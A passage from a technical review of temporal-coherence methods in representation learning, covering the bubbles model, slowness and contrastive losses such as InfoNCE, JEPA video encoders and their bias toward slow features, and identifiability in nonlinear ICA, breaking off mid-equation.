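Slow subspace analysis divides filters into groups with sharp boundaries. *Bubbles* (Hyvärinen, Hurri and Väyrynen, 2003) instead arranges the components on a map. In its probability model, activity comes in patches, each covering one region of the map for one stretch of time. Hyvärinen had proposed the idea shortly before, in *Activity bubbles and natural image sequences*, as a way to combine three properties of natural video: components are rarely active, they stay active for a while, and their neighbours on the map tend to be active at the same time.

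### From rare events to components

The model starts with a non-negative signal $u_\ell(t)$ for each place $\ell$ on the map. This signal is almost always near zero, and its rare large values are the events. Two kernels spread each event. The neighbourhood function $h(k,\ell)$ gives the effect of an event at place $\ell$ on component $k$, and the temporal kernel $\psi(\tau)$ gives its effect $\tau$ steps away:

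$$r_k(t)=\sum_\ell\sum_\tau h(k,\ell)\,\psi(\tau)\,u_\ell(t-\tau).$$

A fixed function $f$ turns this sum into a local standard deviation, which multiplies independent noise:

$$\sigma_k(t)=f\big(r_k(t)\big),\qquad s_k(t)=\sigma_k(t)\,z_k(t),\qquad x(t)=A\,s(t).$$

The noise $z_k(t)$ is Gaussian with unit variance and is drawn independently for each component at each time step. The last equation sums the image features, as in ICA.

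For example, let both kernels equal 1 up to a distance of one and 0 beyond that, and let $f$ be the square root. An event of size 4 at component 3 and step 11 gives components 2 to 4 a standard deviation of 2 from step 10 to step 12. If a second event, of size 5, follows at component 4 and step 13, the two patches overlap at components 3 and 4 on step 12. Their variances add up to 9 there, so the standard deviation is 3.

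Because the noise is independent, each component is uncorrelated with its own past values and with the other components. All the dependence is in their energies, and it extends across time, across the map and across both together.

### The likelihood and what the approximation costs

Fitting the model means finding the filters $w_i$ (the rows of $W=A^{-1}$) that make the observed video most probable. Computing this probability exactly requires an intractable integral over every possible history of events. *Topographic Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki, 2001) presented a way around the same problem for still images, which also works for video.

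Their trick is to choose $f(r)=r^{-1/2}$. Given the events, the density of the components is then

$$\prod_{k,t}\sqrt{\frac{r_k(t)}{2\pi}}\;\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\,r_k(t)\,s_k(t)^2\Big).$$

With a temporal kernel that is symmetric in time, the sum in the exponent rearranges into $-\tfrac12\sum_{j,t}u_j(t)\,e_j(t)$, where

$$e_j(t)=\sum_i\sum_\tau h(i,j)\,\psi(\tau)\,\big(w_i^\top x(t-\tau)\big)^2$$

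is the energy around place $j$ and time $t$. Only the square root of $r_k(t)$ still ties different events together. Keeping a single term of that sum, $h(k,k)\,\psi(0)\,u_k(t)$, breaks the tie. The integral then splits into one-dimensional integrals, which gives

$$\log L(W)\approx\sum_t\sum_j G\big(e_j(t)\big)+T\log|\det W| .$$

$T$ is the number of steps. The function $G$ depends on the distribution of the events. If the events are squares of Gaussian variables, $G(y)=-\log(1+y)$ plus a constant. A common substitute is $-\sqrt y$. Both functions are convex, so for the same average energy they favour patches that are either quiet or very active.

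This convenience has two drawbacks. First, the inverse square root reverses the effect of the events. In the example above, an event of size 4 would lower the standard deviation to one half instead of raising it to 2. Keller and Welling (2021), in *Topographic VAEs learn Equivariant Capsules*, describe the corresponding variables in their model as violated constraints, meaning that a component becomes large only when most of these variables in its neighbourhood are small. So the likelihood used for fitting belongs to a somewhat different model from the one with rare bursts.

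The second drawback is that the result is only a lower bound on the likelihood, and it gets looser as the kernels widen. With nine neighbours and three time steps, for example, the approximation keeps one term out of 27. If the terms are equal, this shrinks the square root by a factor of 5.2 for every component at every step. One neighbourhood may therefore give a higher value than another because the bound is tighter rather than because the grouping is better, so the formula is a poor guide to choosing the kernels.

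The approximation works well in simulations for learning filters with known kernels. Hyvärinen and colleagues generated data from 20 components on a ring and mixed them at random. Their algorithm recovered all the components and their order around the ring, and changing $G$ made little difference. When they set the neighbourhood too small, the algorithm recovered the order only in patches, but setting it somewhat larger than the true one helped. Their simulated data also used the inverse square root and had no time structure, so the simulations tested the bound but did not test the model's bursts of activity over time.

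### Special cases

The two kernels connect the model to several simpler ones.

| Neighbourhood of a component | Temporal kernel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Itself only | One step | Ordinary ICA with sparse components |
| Itself only | Several steps | Temporal coherence of single components |
| A separate block | One step | Independent subspace analysis |
| Overlapping regions of a map | One step | Topographic ICA |
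| Overlapping regions of a map | Several steps | Bubbles |

Separate blocks of components with a temporal kernel spanning several time steps would match the grouping problem most closely, because they give subspaces of fixed size whose energy persists over time.

It's also possible to work out which energy correlations the likelihood rewards. Let $G(y)=y^2$. Hyvärinen and colleagues found this choice adequate in simulations but poor on images. The first part of the likelihood then becomes, for a long recording,

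$$T\sum_{i,k}H(i,k)\sum_\tau\Psi(\tau)\;\mathbb{E}\big[s_i(t)^2\,s_k(t+\tau)^2\big],$$

with $H(i,k)=\sum_j h(i,j)\,h(k,j)$ and $\Psi(\tau)=\sum_{\tau'}\psi(\tau')\,\psi(\tau'+\tau)$. Two components contribute together to the extent that their neighbourhoods overlap. No lag can have more weight than lag zero, so co-activation within a step always counts.

This matters for planes whose gate is usually open, because the energies of their two components are negatively correlated within a step. If the gate is open 90% of the time and the phase is new at every step, the correct pair has a weighted correlation of −0.26 with a kernel that averages over two steps, which is worse than for two unrelated components. Averaging over ten steps raises the correlation to about 0.04.

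### What the model finds in natural video

When trained on natural video, the model learns filters that resemble simple cells. According to Hyvärinen's textbook *Natural Image Statistics*, the filters' preferred orientation and position change smoothly across the map, and the filters for coarse detail are grouped in a separate region. The primary visual cortex has a similar arrangement.

According to the textbook, if two models explain the same things, one should prefer the simpler, so models of video are interesting mainly when they can learn something that still images can't teach. By that standard, time adds very little to the bubbles model. The textbook describes its features as "hardly any different" from those of topographic ICA, which needs only still photographs, and the model's significance as mainly theoretical.

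In the experiment with still photographs, which filters became neighbours on the map depended partly on the neighbourhood chosen before training. Hyvärinen and colleagues took 50,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels from photographs of wildlife and reduced each to 160 numbers with PCA. They placed the 160 components on a two-dimensional grid for easy display and joined its opposite edges to avoid border effects. They then compared neighbourhoods using the same photographs. With neighbourhoods of 3 × 3 components, the fineness of the stripes strongly influenced the order of the map. With 5 × 5, orientation and position overrode it, and the filters themselves became slightly longer. A cross-shaped neighbourhood of five components ordered the map too weakly for the results to be reported.

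They also checked the energy correlations on the finished 3 × 3 map. These fell with distance, as the model predicts, but levelled off above zero. Hyvärinen and colleagues suspected that the patches were too small. In a small patch, even filters that are far apart on the map cover nearly the same part of the scene.

### What it can group

The model learns some of the grouping, because the neighbourhood function specifies only the size and overlap of the groups, and training determines which filters fill them. One example is the two-plane signal, with two blocks of two components and $G(y)=-\sqrt y$. If each block is counted once and time is left out, the correct pairing scores −0.20 per step and the pairing {1,3}, {2,4} scores −0.25. A kernel that averages over two steps increases the difference by about 30%. If the phase stays fixed while the gate is open, the increase almost disappears.

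This fails when the block size is wrong. Rotating the filters within a single block of four doesn't change the block's total energy, so the likelihood contains no information about the planes. Blocks of two have to split a three-dimensional feature. A map with overlapping neighbourhoods has no boundaries between groups, and unrelated features have to be adjacent somewhere on it.

Even finding the correct block would not establish that its components form one multidimensional feature. If a patch of activity has the same standard deviation throughout, its components are independent Gaussian variables while the patch is active, and are therefore separable. They could be two unrelated features that share a gate. The likelihood depends only on sums of energies, so it would group them just as it groups the two coordinates of a circle.

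Two further assumptions make the model hard to use on a residual stream. The determinant requires a square matrix $W$, so there can be no more components than data dimensions, while an SAE usually has many times more latents than dimensions. All components also share one temporal kernel, so a feature that lasts for two tokens and one that lasts for two hundred would get the same smoothing, which would be too much for the first or too little for the second.

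### Models that relaxed the assumptions

A bubble stays at one place on the map, but a moving object may activate one component after another. Keller and Welling's topographic variational autoencoder lets the shared variance move along with the activity. It arranges the components in separate rings and moves the shared variance one place around each ring at every step. It also replaces the linear mixture with neural networks that infer the hidden variables from the input and decode them, so it doesn't need an invertible matrix.

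Keller and Welling compared their model, in which the variance moves around the rings, with a version in which it stays in place, as in bubbles. They used sequences of simple shapes that moved, turned or changed size. For horizontal movement, the correlation between the shift of activity around the rings and the true movement was 1.0 with the moving variance and 0.13 with the stationary one, when both used the same time window. An ordinary autoencoder with neither arrangement reached 0.18. The test suited the new model, because each sequence returned to its start after exactly as many steps as a ring had places. Because the rings were fixed in advance, the test also shows only whether the model follows movement within a group, not whether it can find the group.

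Other models learned the connections, including Hurri and Hyvärinen's two-layer model, which estimated them from video in the same year as bubbles. Hyvärinen describes two later methods in *Publications*, an annotated list of papers. Köster and Hyvärinen (2010) learned the weights of both layers of a model with score matching, which fits a probability model without computing its normalising constant. Sasaki and colleagues (2017) estimated the connections between components in a model that also allows their signed values to be correlated.

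Berkes, Turner and Sahani developed the idea furthest for video, in *A Structured Model of Video Reproduces Primary Visual Cortical Organisation*. Each feature in their model has a binary gate that tends to keep its state, and several continuous values that change smoothly while the gate is open. Training also estimates how smoothly each feature's values change, so features can have different timescales. They started with 30 groups of six dimensions each and used a Bayesian method to prune the dimensions that the data did not support. On video from a camera on a cat's head, most groups shrank to between two and four dimensions. In total, 96 directions remained for an input of 81 dimensions, so the model also slightly exceeded the limit on the number of components.

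They then shuffled the frames and trained the model again. Some groups disappeared, but most of the remaining ones kept all six dimensions, and the total number of dimensions rose to 122. Filters in the same group still agreed in orientation, but much less in how fine their stripes were. The model treated more of the shuffled data as noise and fitted new video less well. Groups were limited to six dimensions, so they might have grown larger with a higher limit.

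The shuffling experiment is better evidence for temporal grouping than the bubbles experiment. With fixed neighbourhoods, the bubbles experiment gave nearly the same result on video as on photographs, but when the group size was free, the order of the frames changed which dimensions stayed together. The shuffling experiment doesn't isolate energy coherence, though, because shuffling destroyed both the smooth change of the signed values and the persistence of the gates, and either could have kept the groups small.

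## Slowness penalties in deep networks and their replacement by contrastive learning

Around 2009, researchers began to use slowness to train deep networks, which compute much more complicated functions of an image than the energies of a few filters. SFA's eigenproblem doesn't carry over to such networks, because their outputs $z_t$ depend on the weights of many layers at once. Training instead changes the weights in small steps to reduce a loss. The obvious loss is the squared change between consecutive frames,

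$$\sum_t\|z_t-z_{t-1}\|^2 .$$

### Collapse and three remedies

On its own, the slowness loss leads to collapse, because the network can lower it by shrinking its outputs. SFA avoids this with exact constraints on variance and correlation, but deep networks need a method that works with gradient steps on small batches.

One way to prevent a network's features from becoming constant is to require a decoder to reconstruct the input from them. Another is to decorrelate the features, an approach that *Slow and steady feature analysis* (Jayaraman and Grauman, 2015) traces to work by Bergstra and Bengio on handwritten digits. Decorrelation also needs a constraint on the variance, because outputs that are all zero have zero covariance. A third way is to use a margin, which requires frames that are far apart in time to have outputs at least a distance $\delta$ apart.

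Mobahi, Collobert and Weston (2009), in *Deep Learning from Temporal Coherence in Video*, used the margin to help a network recognise objects. For two frames with outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$ in the network's next-to-last layer, their loss was

$$L_{\mathrm{coh}}=\begin{cases}\|z_1-z_2\|_1 & \text{if the frames are consecutive,}\\ \max\big(0,\ \delta-\|z_1-z_2\|_1\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

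A collapsed network has a loss of $\delta$ on every non-consecutive pair. Training alternated between a labelled image, a consecutive pair and a random pair.

The main test used COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable, taken every 5 degrees of rotation. The network received labels for four views of each object and had to recognise the object in the other 68. Its accuracy was 71.5% without video and 92.3% when all of COIL-100 served as an unlabelled video. That video included the test images, so a second experiment was fairer. It tested the network on 30 of the objects and used a video of the other 70, which raised accuracy from 84.9% to 95.0%. A video of toy animals gave a smaller gain on all 100 objects, from 71.5% to 78.7%.

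The order of the frames here provides much of the information that labels would. All 72 views of an object follow one another, so only 99 of the 7,199 consecutive pairs join different objects. Mobahi and colleagues also tried photographs of faces that did not come from a video, placing all ten pictures of each person in a row. With one labelled picture per person, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 90.4%.

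### Networks with explicit groups

Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Learning of Invariant Features via Simulated Fixations in Video*, chose reconstruction, and their network has subspaces built into it. Each output pools two squared filter responses, and training minimises

$$\lambda\sum_t\|p_t-p_{t+1}\|_1+\sum_t\|x_t-W^\top Wx_t\|_2^2,\qquad p_t=\sqrt{H\,(Wx_t)^2}.$$

The square and the root apply to each entry separately, and each row of $H$ adds up two neighbouring squares. An output is therefore the length of the input's projection onto a plane, if the two filters are perpendicular and of unit length. (In practice they also added a sparsity penalty on $p_t$.)

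In the two-plane test signal, with the four true components as filters, reconstruction is perfect under any pairing, so only the slowness term can favour one. With the correct pairs, each output equals its gate, and the outputs change by a total of 0.036 per step on average, compared with about 0.16 for the pairs {1,3} and {2,4}. If the phase stays fixed while a gate is open, the total for the wrong pairs falls to 0.043, so the slowness term only weakly favours the correct ones.

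On natural video, the two filters in a pair usually ended up a quarter of a cycle apart in phase, as in the standard model of a complex cell. Zou and colleagues stacked two such layers and tested the features on still images from other sources. Adding the slowness term raised accuracy from 56.5% to 61.0% on STL-10, a ten-class dataset, and from 82.0% to 87.0% on COIL-100.

The training patches followed a moving object for 20 frames, the way an eye does. Tracking removes much of the object's shift across the patch, so the second layer became less tolerant of shifts and more tolerant of rotation and zoom than when it was trained on untracked video. As in Berkes and Wiskott's simulations, the changes present in the data determined what the network pooled.

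Goroshin, Bruna and colleagues (2014), in *Unsupervised Learning of Spatiotemporally Coherent Metrics*, objected to the margin. It rules out a constant output, but it doesn't ensure that the features carry much information about the input, and in high dimensions it is easy to keep random pairs apart. They replaced it with reconstruction in a network that first computes non-negative activations $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_ex)$ and then pools them in groups $P_i$. For neighbouring frames $t$ and $t'$, the loss is

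$$\sum_{\tau\in\{t,t'\}}\Big(\|W_dh_\tau-x_\tau\|^2+\alpha\|h_\tau\|_1\Big)+\beta\sum_i\Big|\,\|h_t\|_{P_i}-\|h_{t'}\|_{P_i}\Big| ,$$

where $\|h\|_{P_i}$ is the root of the summed squares within a group. The first bracket is the usual sparse autoencoder loss, so this is a sparse autoencoder with slow groups. The decoder works from the activations before pooling, which lets the pooled outputs ignore where exactly an edge lies.

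On small patches from films, with 512 filters in groups of four, setting $\alpha=0$ produced wave-shaped filters that covered the whole patch. Most groups contained shifted versions of a single wave. With the sparsity penalty, the filters became compact. This agrees with Lies and colleagues, who also attributed compact filters to sparseness rather than slowness.

A second experiment, on about 150,000 frames from YouTube, isolates the effect of slowness on grouping. With $\beta=0$, the filters in a group had nothing visible in common, whereas with $\beta=2$ most groups held filters of similar colour or shape. Goroshin and colleagues also trained a version that made whole groups sparse instead of slow, and the filters within a group became almost identical. This is expected from the conflict between sparseness and slowness in the formula for pooled energy.

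They then compared these features with features learned with a margin loss. For a given frame, they found the nearest neighbours in feature space and checked how many came from the same scene. They did the same with object classes on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. They scored two-layer networks by the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Loss | Same scene | Same class |
|---|---|---|
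| Reconstruction, sparsity and slow groups | 0.300 | 0.310 |
| Reconstruction and sparse groups | 0.285 | 0.281 |
| Margin | 0.378 | 0.268 |

The margin loss performed best on the temporal task, which it optimises almost directly, and worst at recognising classes. Goroshin and colleagues concluded that temporal coherence alone is not enough to produce meaningful features.

### Ranking and steadiness

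Despite this objection, researchers who wanted to train large networks mostly went on pushing frames apart, which needs no decoder. Wang and Gupta (2015), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations using Videos*, tracked moving patches for 30 frames in 100,000 YouTube videos and so obtained 8 million patches. Each training example was a triplet: the first patch of a track, the last patch of the same track, and a patch from another video. With $D$ as one minus the cosine similarity of two outputs, the loss was

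$$\max\big(0,\ D(x,x^+)-D(x,x^-)+M\big),\qquad M=0.5 .$$

This requires only that the unrelated patch $x^-$ be farther away than the tracked patch $x^+$ by at least the margin $M$. If all outputs point in the same direction, every triplet has a loss of 0.5. Most random triplets soon satisfied the condition and stopped contributing to training, so after ten passes through the data, Wang and Gupta used only the four unrelated patches with the highest loss in each batch.

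After fine-tuning to detect objects in PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard benchmark, the network reached a mean average precision of 47.5%, compared with 44.0% for a network trained from scratch. An ensemble of three reached 52.0%, close to the 54.4% of an ensemble pretrained on ImageNet's labelled images. Much of this closeness depended on the fine-tuning, since without it a single network scored 26.1% and one pretrained on ImageNet scored 40.4%.

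Jayaraman and Grauman questioned the goal itself. A slow representation of a walking person has to ignore the walking. They added a second loss, on triplets of evenly spaced frames $a,b,c$, which asks for steady change instead:

$$z_b-z_a\approx z_c-z_b .$$

A constant output also satisfies the steadiness loss, so that loss has its own margin and is trained alongside the slowness loss. On NORB, a set of toys seen from many angles, accuracy with six labelled images per toy was 24.6% without any temporal loss, 39.2% with the better of two slowness losses and 42.8% with steadiness added. Gains were smaller in absolute terms on scenes (from 1.2% to 1.7%) and human actions (from 19.3% to 21.0%), which were very hard tasks with tiny images and few labels.

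Steadiness suits features that rotate slowly. If a point moves around a unit circle by 10 degrees per step, its position changes by 0.17 each time, but each change differs from the previous one by only 0.03. At 90 degrees per step, the two numbers are 1.4 and 2, so steadiness does not help with the fast rotation on which linear SFA failed. A learned predictor could handle both slow and fast rotation.

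### From the margin to InfoNCE

The triplet loss becomes a modern contrastive loss in two steps. Write $s_+$ for the similarity of the related pair and $s_-$ for that of the unrelated pair. First, replace the hinge $\max(0,M+s_--s_+)$ with a smooth curve of similar shape:

$$\log\big(1+e^{s_--s_+}\big)=-\log\frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+}+e^{s_-}} .$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that picks the related example out of two. The second step is to make it pick the related example from among many unrelated ones, by adding a term for each unrelated example to the denominator. The gradient then gives most weight to the unrelated examples with the highest similarity, which reduces the need for a separate search for hard ones.

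van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, derived the same form from a prediction problem and called it InfoNCE. An encoder turns each input $x_t$ into a vector $z_t$, and a recurrent network summarises the vectors up to time $t$ in a context $c_t$. The task is to recognise the input that occurs $k$ steps later.

Suppose a list holds $N$ inputs. One, at an unknown place $d$, is the true continuation, drawn from $p(x_{t+k}\mid c_t)$, and the other $N-1$ are random draws from $p(x)$. If the true one is at place $i$, the probability of the whole list is $p(x_i\mid c_t)\prod_{l\ne i}p(x_l)$. Dividing by the product of all the $p(x_l)$ and applying Bayes' rule gives

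$$P(d=i\mid X,c_t)=\frac{r(x_i)}{\sum_jr(x_j)},\qquad r(x)=\frac{p(x\mid c_t)}{p(x)} .$$

A network that scores each candidate with a positive number $f$ and minimises

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{f(x_{t+k},c_t)}{\sum_jf(x_j,c_t)}\right]$$

therefore does best when $f$ is proportional to $r$. This ratio is also the link weight in the graph version of SFA, which the spectral contrastive loss approximates.

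Contrastive predictive coding uses $f=\exp(z^\top W_kc_t)$, with a separate matrix $W_k$ for each lag. Writing out the logarithm splits the loss for one example into two terms:

$$L=\underbrace{-\,z_{t+k}^\top W_kc_t}_{\text{match the future}}+\underbrace{\log\sum_j\exp\big(z_j^\top W_kc_t\big)}_{\text{prevent collapse}} .$$

The connection to slowness is clearest in a special case. Let the context be the current output, let $W_k$ be the identity matrix, and give all outputs unit length. Then $z_j^\top z_t=1-\tfrac12\|z_j-z_t\|^2$, and the loss at a lag of one step is

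$$L=\underbrace{\tfrac12\|z_{t+1}-z_t\|^2}_{\text{slowness}}+\underbrace{\log\sum_je^{-\frac12\|z_j-z_t\|^2}}_{\text{prevents collapse}} .$$

The first term is the original slowness penalty. The second falls as the random examples move away from $z_t$. If all outputs are equal, the first term is zero but the second is $\log N$, so the total loss is the same as for random guessing. With a general $W_k$, the first term rewards predictability instead of slowness. For example, a matrix that turns vectors by 90 degrees can predict the fast rotation.

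van den Oord and colleagues also showed that $\log N-L$ is a lower bound on the mutual information between the context and the future input. This bound gave the loss its name, but it doesn't explain why the features are good. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and Xu (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that InfoNCE isn't a valid estimator of mutual information. They corrected it, and the more accurate version did not produce better features in later tasks. They credit the benefit to learning the density ratio.

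The best evidence about the role of time comes from speech. The network trained on 100 hours of audiobooks read by 251 speakers, in steps of 10 milliseconds. A linear classifier on its features then identified the speaker with 97.4% accuracy and the phone (the individual speech sound) with 64.6%, compared with 17.6% and 39.7% for standard acoustic features. Predicting up to 12 steps ahead worked best. A network that predicted only two steps ahead reached 28.5% on phones, hardly better than an untrained one (27.6%). Neighbouring moments of sound are so alike that the network can presumably match them without learning anything about speech.

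The choice of unrelated examples also mattered. Phone accuracy was 57.3% when they all came from other recordings, by a mix of speakers, and 65.2% when they all came from the same recording as the true continuation. When the examples come from other recordings, the network can often identify the true continuation by voice alone, which is the slowest feature in the signal. It can't do this when the unrelated examples have the same voice.

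### Training without unrelated examples

One can also go back to constraints like those of SFA. VICReg, a method first developed for images, has a variance term

$$\max\Big(0,\ \gamma-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_j)+\epsilon}\Big)$$

for each output $j$ and a covariance term that penalises correlations between outputs, both measured over a batch. ($\gamma$ is the desired standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant.) If these accompany a penalty on the change between consecutive frames, the result is essentially SFA with soft constraints.

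In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a predictor replaces the slowness penalty. One encoder represents the visible part of the input, another represents a hidden part or the next frame, and the predictor predicts the second representation from the first. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) says that JEPAs avoid collapse largely because of an asymmetry between the encoders. Gradients update only the first encoder, and the second's weights are often a moving average of the first's. Collapse to a constant output would still give zero loss, so this safeguard depends on how training proceeds, not on the objective.

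### Slow distractors

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, found that replacing slowness with prediction doesn't remove the preference for things that don't move. They made a million short videos of a dot moving by known amounts over random noise or photographs, and gave the predictor each movement. JEPAs trained with VICReg or InfoNCE ignored the background and located the dot well when the background changed at every frame, but failed to locate the dot when the background stayed fixed within each video, even after a search over 100 settings for each type and level of noise. A network that reconstructed the images did well in both cases, unless the background was much brighter than the dot.

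An encoder can reduce the prediction error to zero by copying the noise from the image into its outputs, if the predictor returns its input unchanged. This also satisfies the variance and covariance terms, because the noise differs from video to video and its pixels are independent. InfoNCE has the same weakness, since the noise is enough to tell videos apart.

In another experiment, each video had three dots, and a linear readout had to locate them. The reported errors are for a unit square, where always guessing the centre gives an error of about 0.3.

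| Training | Dot with known movements | Dot with unknown movements | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with InfoNCE | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |

The first dot is almost as predictable as the third, because the network receives its movements as input, but both JEPAs encoded little about it. A stationary dot can fill a representation of 512 numbers by itself, even though its position has only two coordinates, because many different nonlinear functions of a fixed position are uncorrelated with one another and constant in time.

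Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) give a more general account in *Predictive Closure*. They prove that an ideally trained JEPA keeps the set of features whose present values carry the most information about that same set's next values, among all the sets its representation can hold exactly. A feature that hardly changes can be predicted from its own present value, so keeping it does not require keeping other features to predict it. Slowness is then a special case of predictability that depends on the time step. They use this to explain why, in *MotionJEPA* (Karmann and colleagues, 2026), a JEPA trained on the video game Pong encoded the score and suppressed the ball.

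Unlike slowness, the account also predicts that a JEPA will represent a feature that changes unpredictably if that feature helps predict the rest of the next frame. Levy and colleagues tested this with image sequences containing a traffic light that changed at random. The more the light's current colour determined which of two pictures would stay in the next frame, the better the JEPA represented the light. They used artificial scenes and a representation with only three dimensions, so the size of the effect in large models is unknown.

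This selection of whole sets comes close to grouping. In the fast rotation where linear SFA failed, neither coordinate alone carries any information about its own next value, but the pair carries 2.4 bits about its next value. The objective therefore favors keeping both coordinates or neither. But features can predict one another without forming one multidimensional feature, as with a traffic light and the cyclist who waits for it.

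### How networks learn from video now

The V-JEPA models are now a leading family of video encoders. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), which introduced the first one, lists slow feature analysis and slow subspaces among its forerunners and describes prediction as a step beyond local invariance. The model receives 16-frame clips with most of the patches missing. According to *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (2025), training minimises the absolute difference between predicted and actual features, and a moving average of the encoder produces the targets.

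*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) scaled this up to longer clips and more than a million hours of video. According to *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (2026), version 2.1 changed where and how the prediction loss applies to improve the features of individual patches. *LeVJEPA* (2026) is an attempt at video pretraining without the usual heuristics. Levy and colleagues describe other recent JEPAs that prevent collapse by pushing the outputs towards a chosen distribution.

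The V-JEPA loss contains no slowness term, but the objective is still biased toward slow features, and researchers now treat this bias mainly as a fault to correct. Karmann and colleagues call the loss of fast-moving content "temporal feature collapse" and designed their method to prevent it.

### What grouping lost

Zou and colleagues' network has planes visible in its weights, and Goroshin and colleagues' network has groups of four. InfoNCE and JEPA losses apply to the whole output vector without dividing it into parts. Replacing $z$ by $Az$ and $W_k$ by $(A^\top)^{-1}W_k$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves every InfoNCE score unchanged, and the context network can undo $A$ at its input. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that a JEPA with zero prediction error has the same freedom, since any invertible linear map of its representation gives an equally good solution once the predictor adapts.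 Requiring uncorrelated outputs of equal variance leaves only rotations, but a rotation can still mix any two subspaces.

A network trained with these losses can also discard the values of a feature. In the two-plane signal, the density ratio depends only on the gates, because the phases are new at every step. For one plane, the ratio is 9.1 if the gate is open at both steps, 0.1 if it is open at only one, and 1.1 if it is closed at both. The best possible network can therefore output two numbers that encode which gates are open, or any invertible linear mixture of the two, and omit where on its circle each point lies. To recover the planes, one would have to unmix the outputs and then trace each one back to the components it depends on.

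*Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* restores the divisions by hand, partitioning the channels of V-JEPA's features during training. As with the earlier pooling networks, the designer has to choose the partition before knowing whether it fits the data.

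## What temporal structure can and cannot identify

A contrastive loss doesn't change when an invertible matrix mixes the network's outputs, so a low loss isn't evidence that any single output corresponds to one feature. The more general question is whether the data determine the features at all. Suppose hidden sources $s(t)$ produce the data through a mixing function, $x(t)=f(s(t))$. The sources are identifiable if any two models that satisfy the same assumptions and produce the same data distribution must also have the same sources, apart from stated differences.

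Differences in the order or sign of the sources are harmless because both are arbitrary. One can flip a source's sign and compensate in the mixing. Rotation is harmless only within a subspace that belongs to one feature, such as either plane of the two-plane test signal, where the choice of axes is arbitrary. A rotation that mixes the two planes would destroy the grouping.

### Linear mixtures

If the mixing is a square matrix and the sources are independent, whitening the data leaves only a rotation to find. Second-order ICA chooses the rotation that removes correlations between different outputs at a given lag. With a lag of one step, it is equivalent to linear SFA because, as Blaschke and colleagues show, both methods diagonalise the same matrix of lagged correlations. This determines the rotation only if the sources all have different autocorrelations at that lag, since these are the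 matrix's eigenvalues.

Two sources are enough to show why. Give them unit variance and autocorrelations $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, and rotate them by an angle $\theta$:

$$u=s_1\cos\theta+s_2\sin\theta,\qquad v=-s_1\sin\theta+s_2\cos\theta .$$

The lagged correlation between the two outputs is then

$$\langle u(t)\,v(t+1)\rangle=(\rho_2-\rho_1)\sin\theta\cos\theta .$$

If two sources have autocorrelations of 0.9 and 0.5, mixing them equally ($\theta=45°$) gives a lagged cross-correlation of −0.2 between the outputs, so the method rejects the mixture. If both autocorrelations are 0.9, the cross-correlation is zero at every angle. The method then can't distinguish the sources from their mixtures, just as SFA can't distinguish equally slow outputs from mixtures of them, and more data won't help.

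Using more lags might separate sources that a single lag cannot. Two sources that both have an autocorrelation of 0.9 at lag one could have autocorrelations of 0.35 and 0.70 at lag ten, where an equal mixture of them can be distinguished from either source. Blaschke and colleagues recommend using several lags together for robustness, but only up to the length of the sources' memory, because longer lags add only noise. If the autocorrelations agree at every lag, a method has to use information beyond second-order statistics, such as the shape of the distributions.

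Using more lags doesn't help group the two coordinates of a steady rotation, though. Blaschke and colleagues give the example of $\sin t$ and $\cos t$. The usual algorithm averages the lagged correlations over both directions of time, so the cross terms cancel at every lag and the algorithm treats the two coordinates as independent sources.

### Nonlinear mixtures

When the mixing can be nonlinear, independence is far too weak a requirement to identify the sources. For example, suppose we have two independent standard Gaussian sources and rotate each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. The two new coordinates are also independent standard Gaussians, so without temporal structure we can't tell them from the original sources.

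Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, used changes in the sources' variance to rule such solutions out. Their method cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to tell which segment each data point came from. Assume that the log-density of source $i$ in segment $\tau$ is $\lambda_i(\tau)\,q(s_i)$ plus a constant. For a Gaussian source, $q(s)=-s^2/2$ and $\lambda_i$ is one over the variance. The best possible classifier has to compute

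$$\log p_\tau(x)-\log p_1(x)=\sum_i\big(\lambda_i(\tau)-\lambda_i(1)\big)\,q(s_i)+\text{constant}.$$

The mixing function drops out because it distorts the density in the same way in every segment. The network's last layer must therefore contain the $q(s_i)$ up to an invertible linear map, which linear ICA can undo. For sources whose variance changes, the signs can also be recovered, so each source is identified up to an increasing or decreasing function.

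The theorem assumes independent sources, a smooth invertible mixing, as many outputs as sources and unlimited data. It also requires the sources' $\lambda_i$ to vary across segments so that none is a weighted sum of the others. The components of one plane break this last condition because their variances always rise and fall together. In a Gaussian version of the two-plane signal, with one variance per plane, the equation contains only the energies $s_1^2+s_2^2$ and $s_3^2+s_4^2$. The network would learn these two energies, and linear ICA could separate them even if they were equally slow. The method can therefore still find the planes when the theorem fails for single components, though two unrelated features with a shared gate would look just like one plane.

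In practice, someone has to choose the segments. *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020) removes this step by using a hidden Markov model to infer them. In Hyvärinen and Morioka's simulations with 20 sources, the network became harder to train as the mixing became more nonlinear.

Sources with constant statistics can be identifiable too, if each one depends on its own past. In permutation-contrastive learning, which Hyvarinen and Morioka (2017), in *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources*, introduced, a network learns to distinguish short windows of the data from windows whose time order has been scrambled. Let $p(a,b)$ be the density of a source's values at two successive steps. Their theorem requires that

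$$\frac{\partial^2\log p(a,b)}{\partial a\,\partial b}$$

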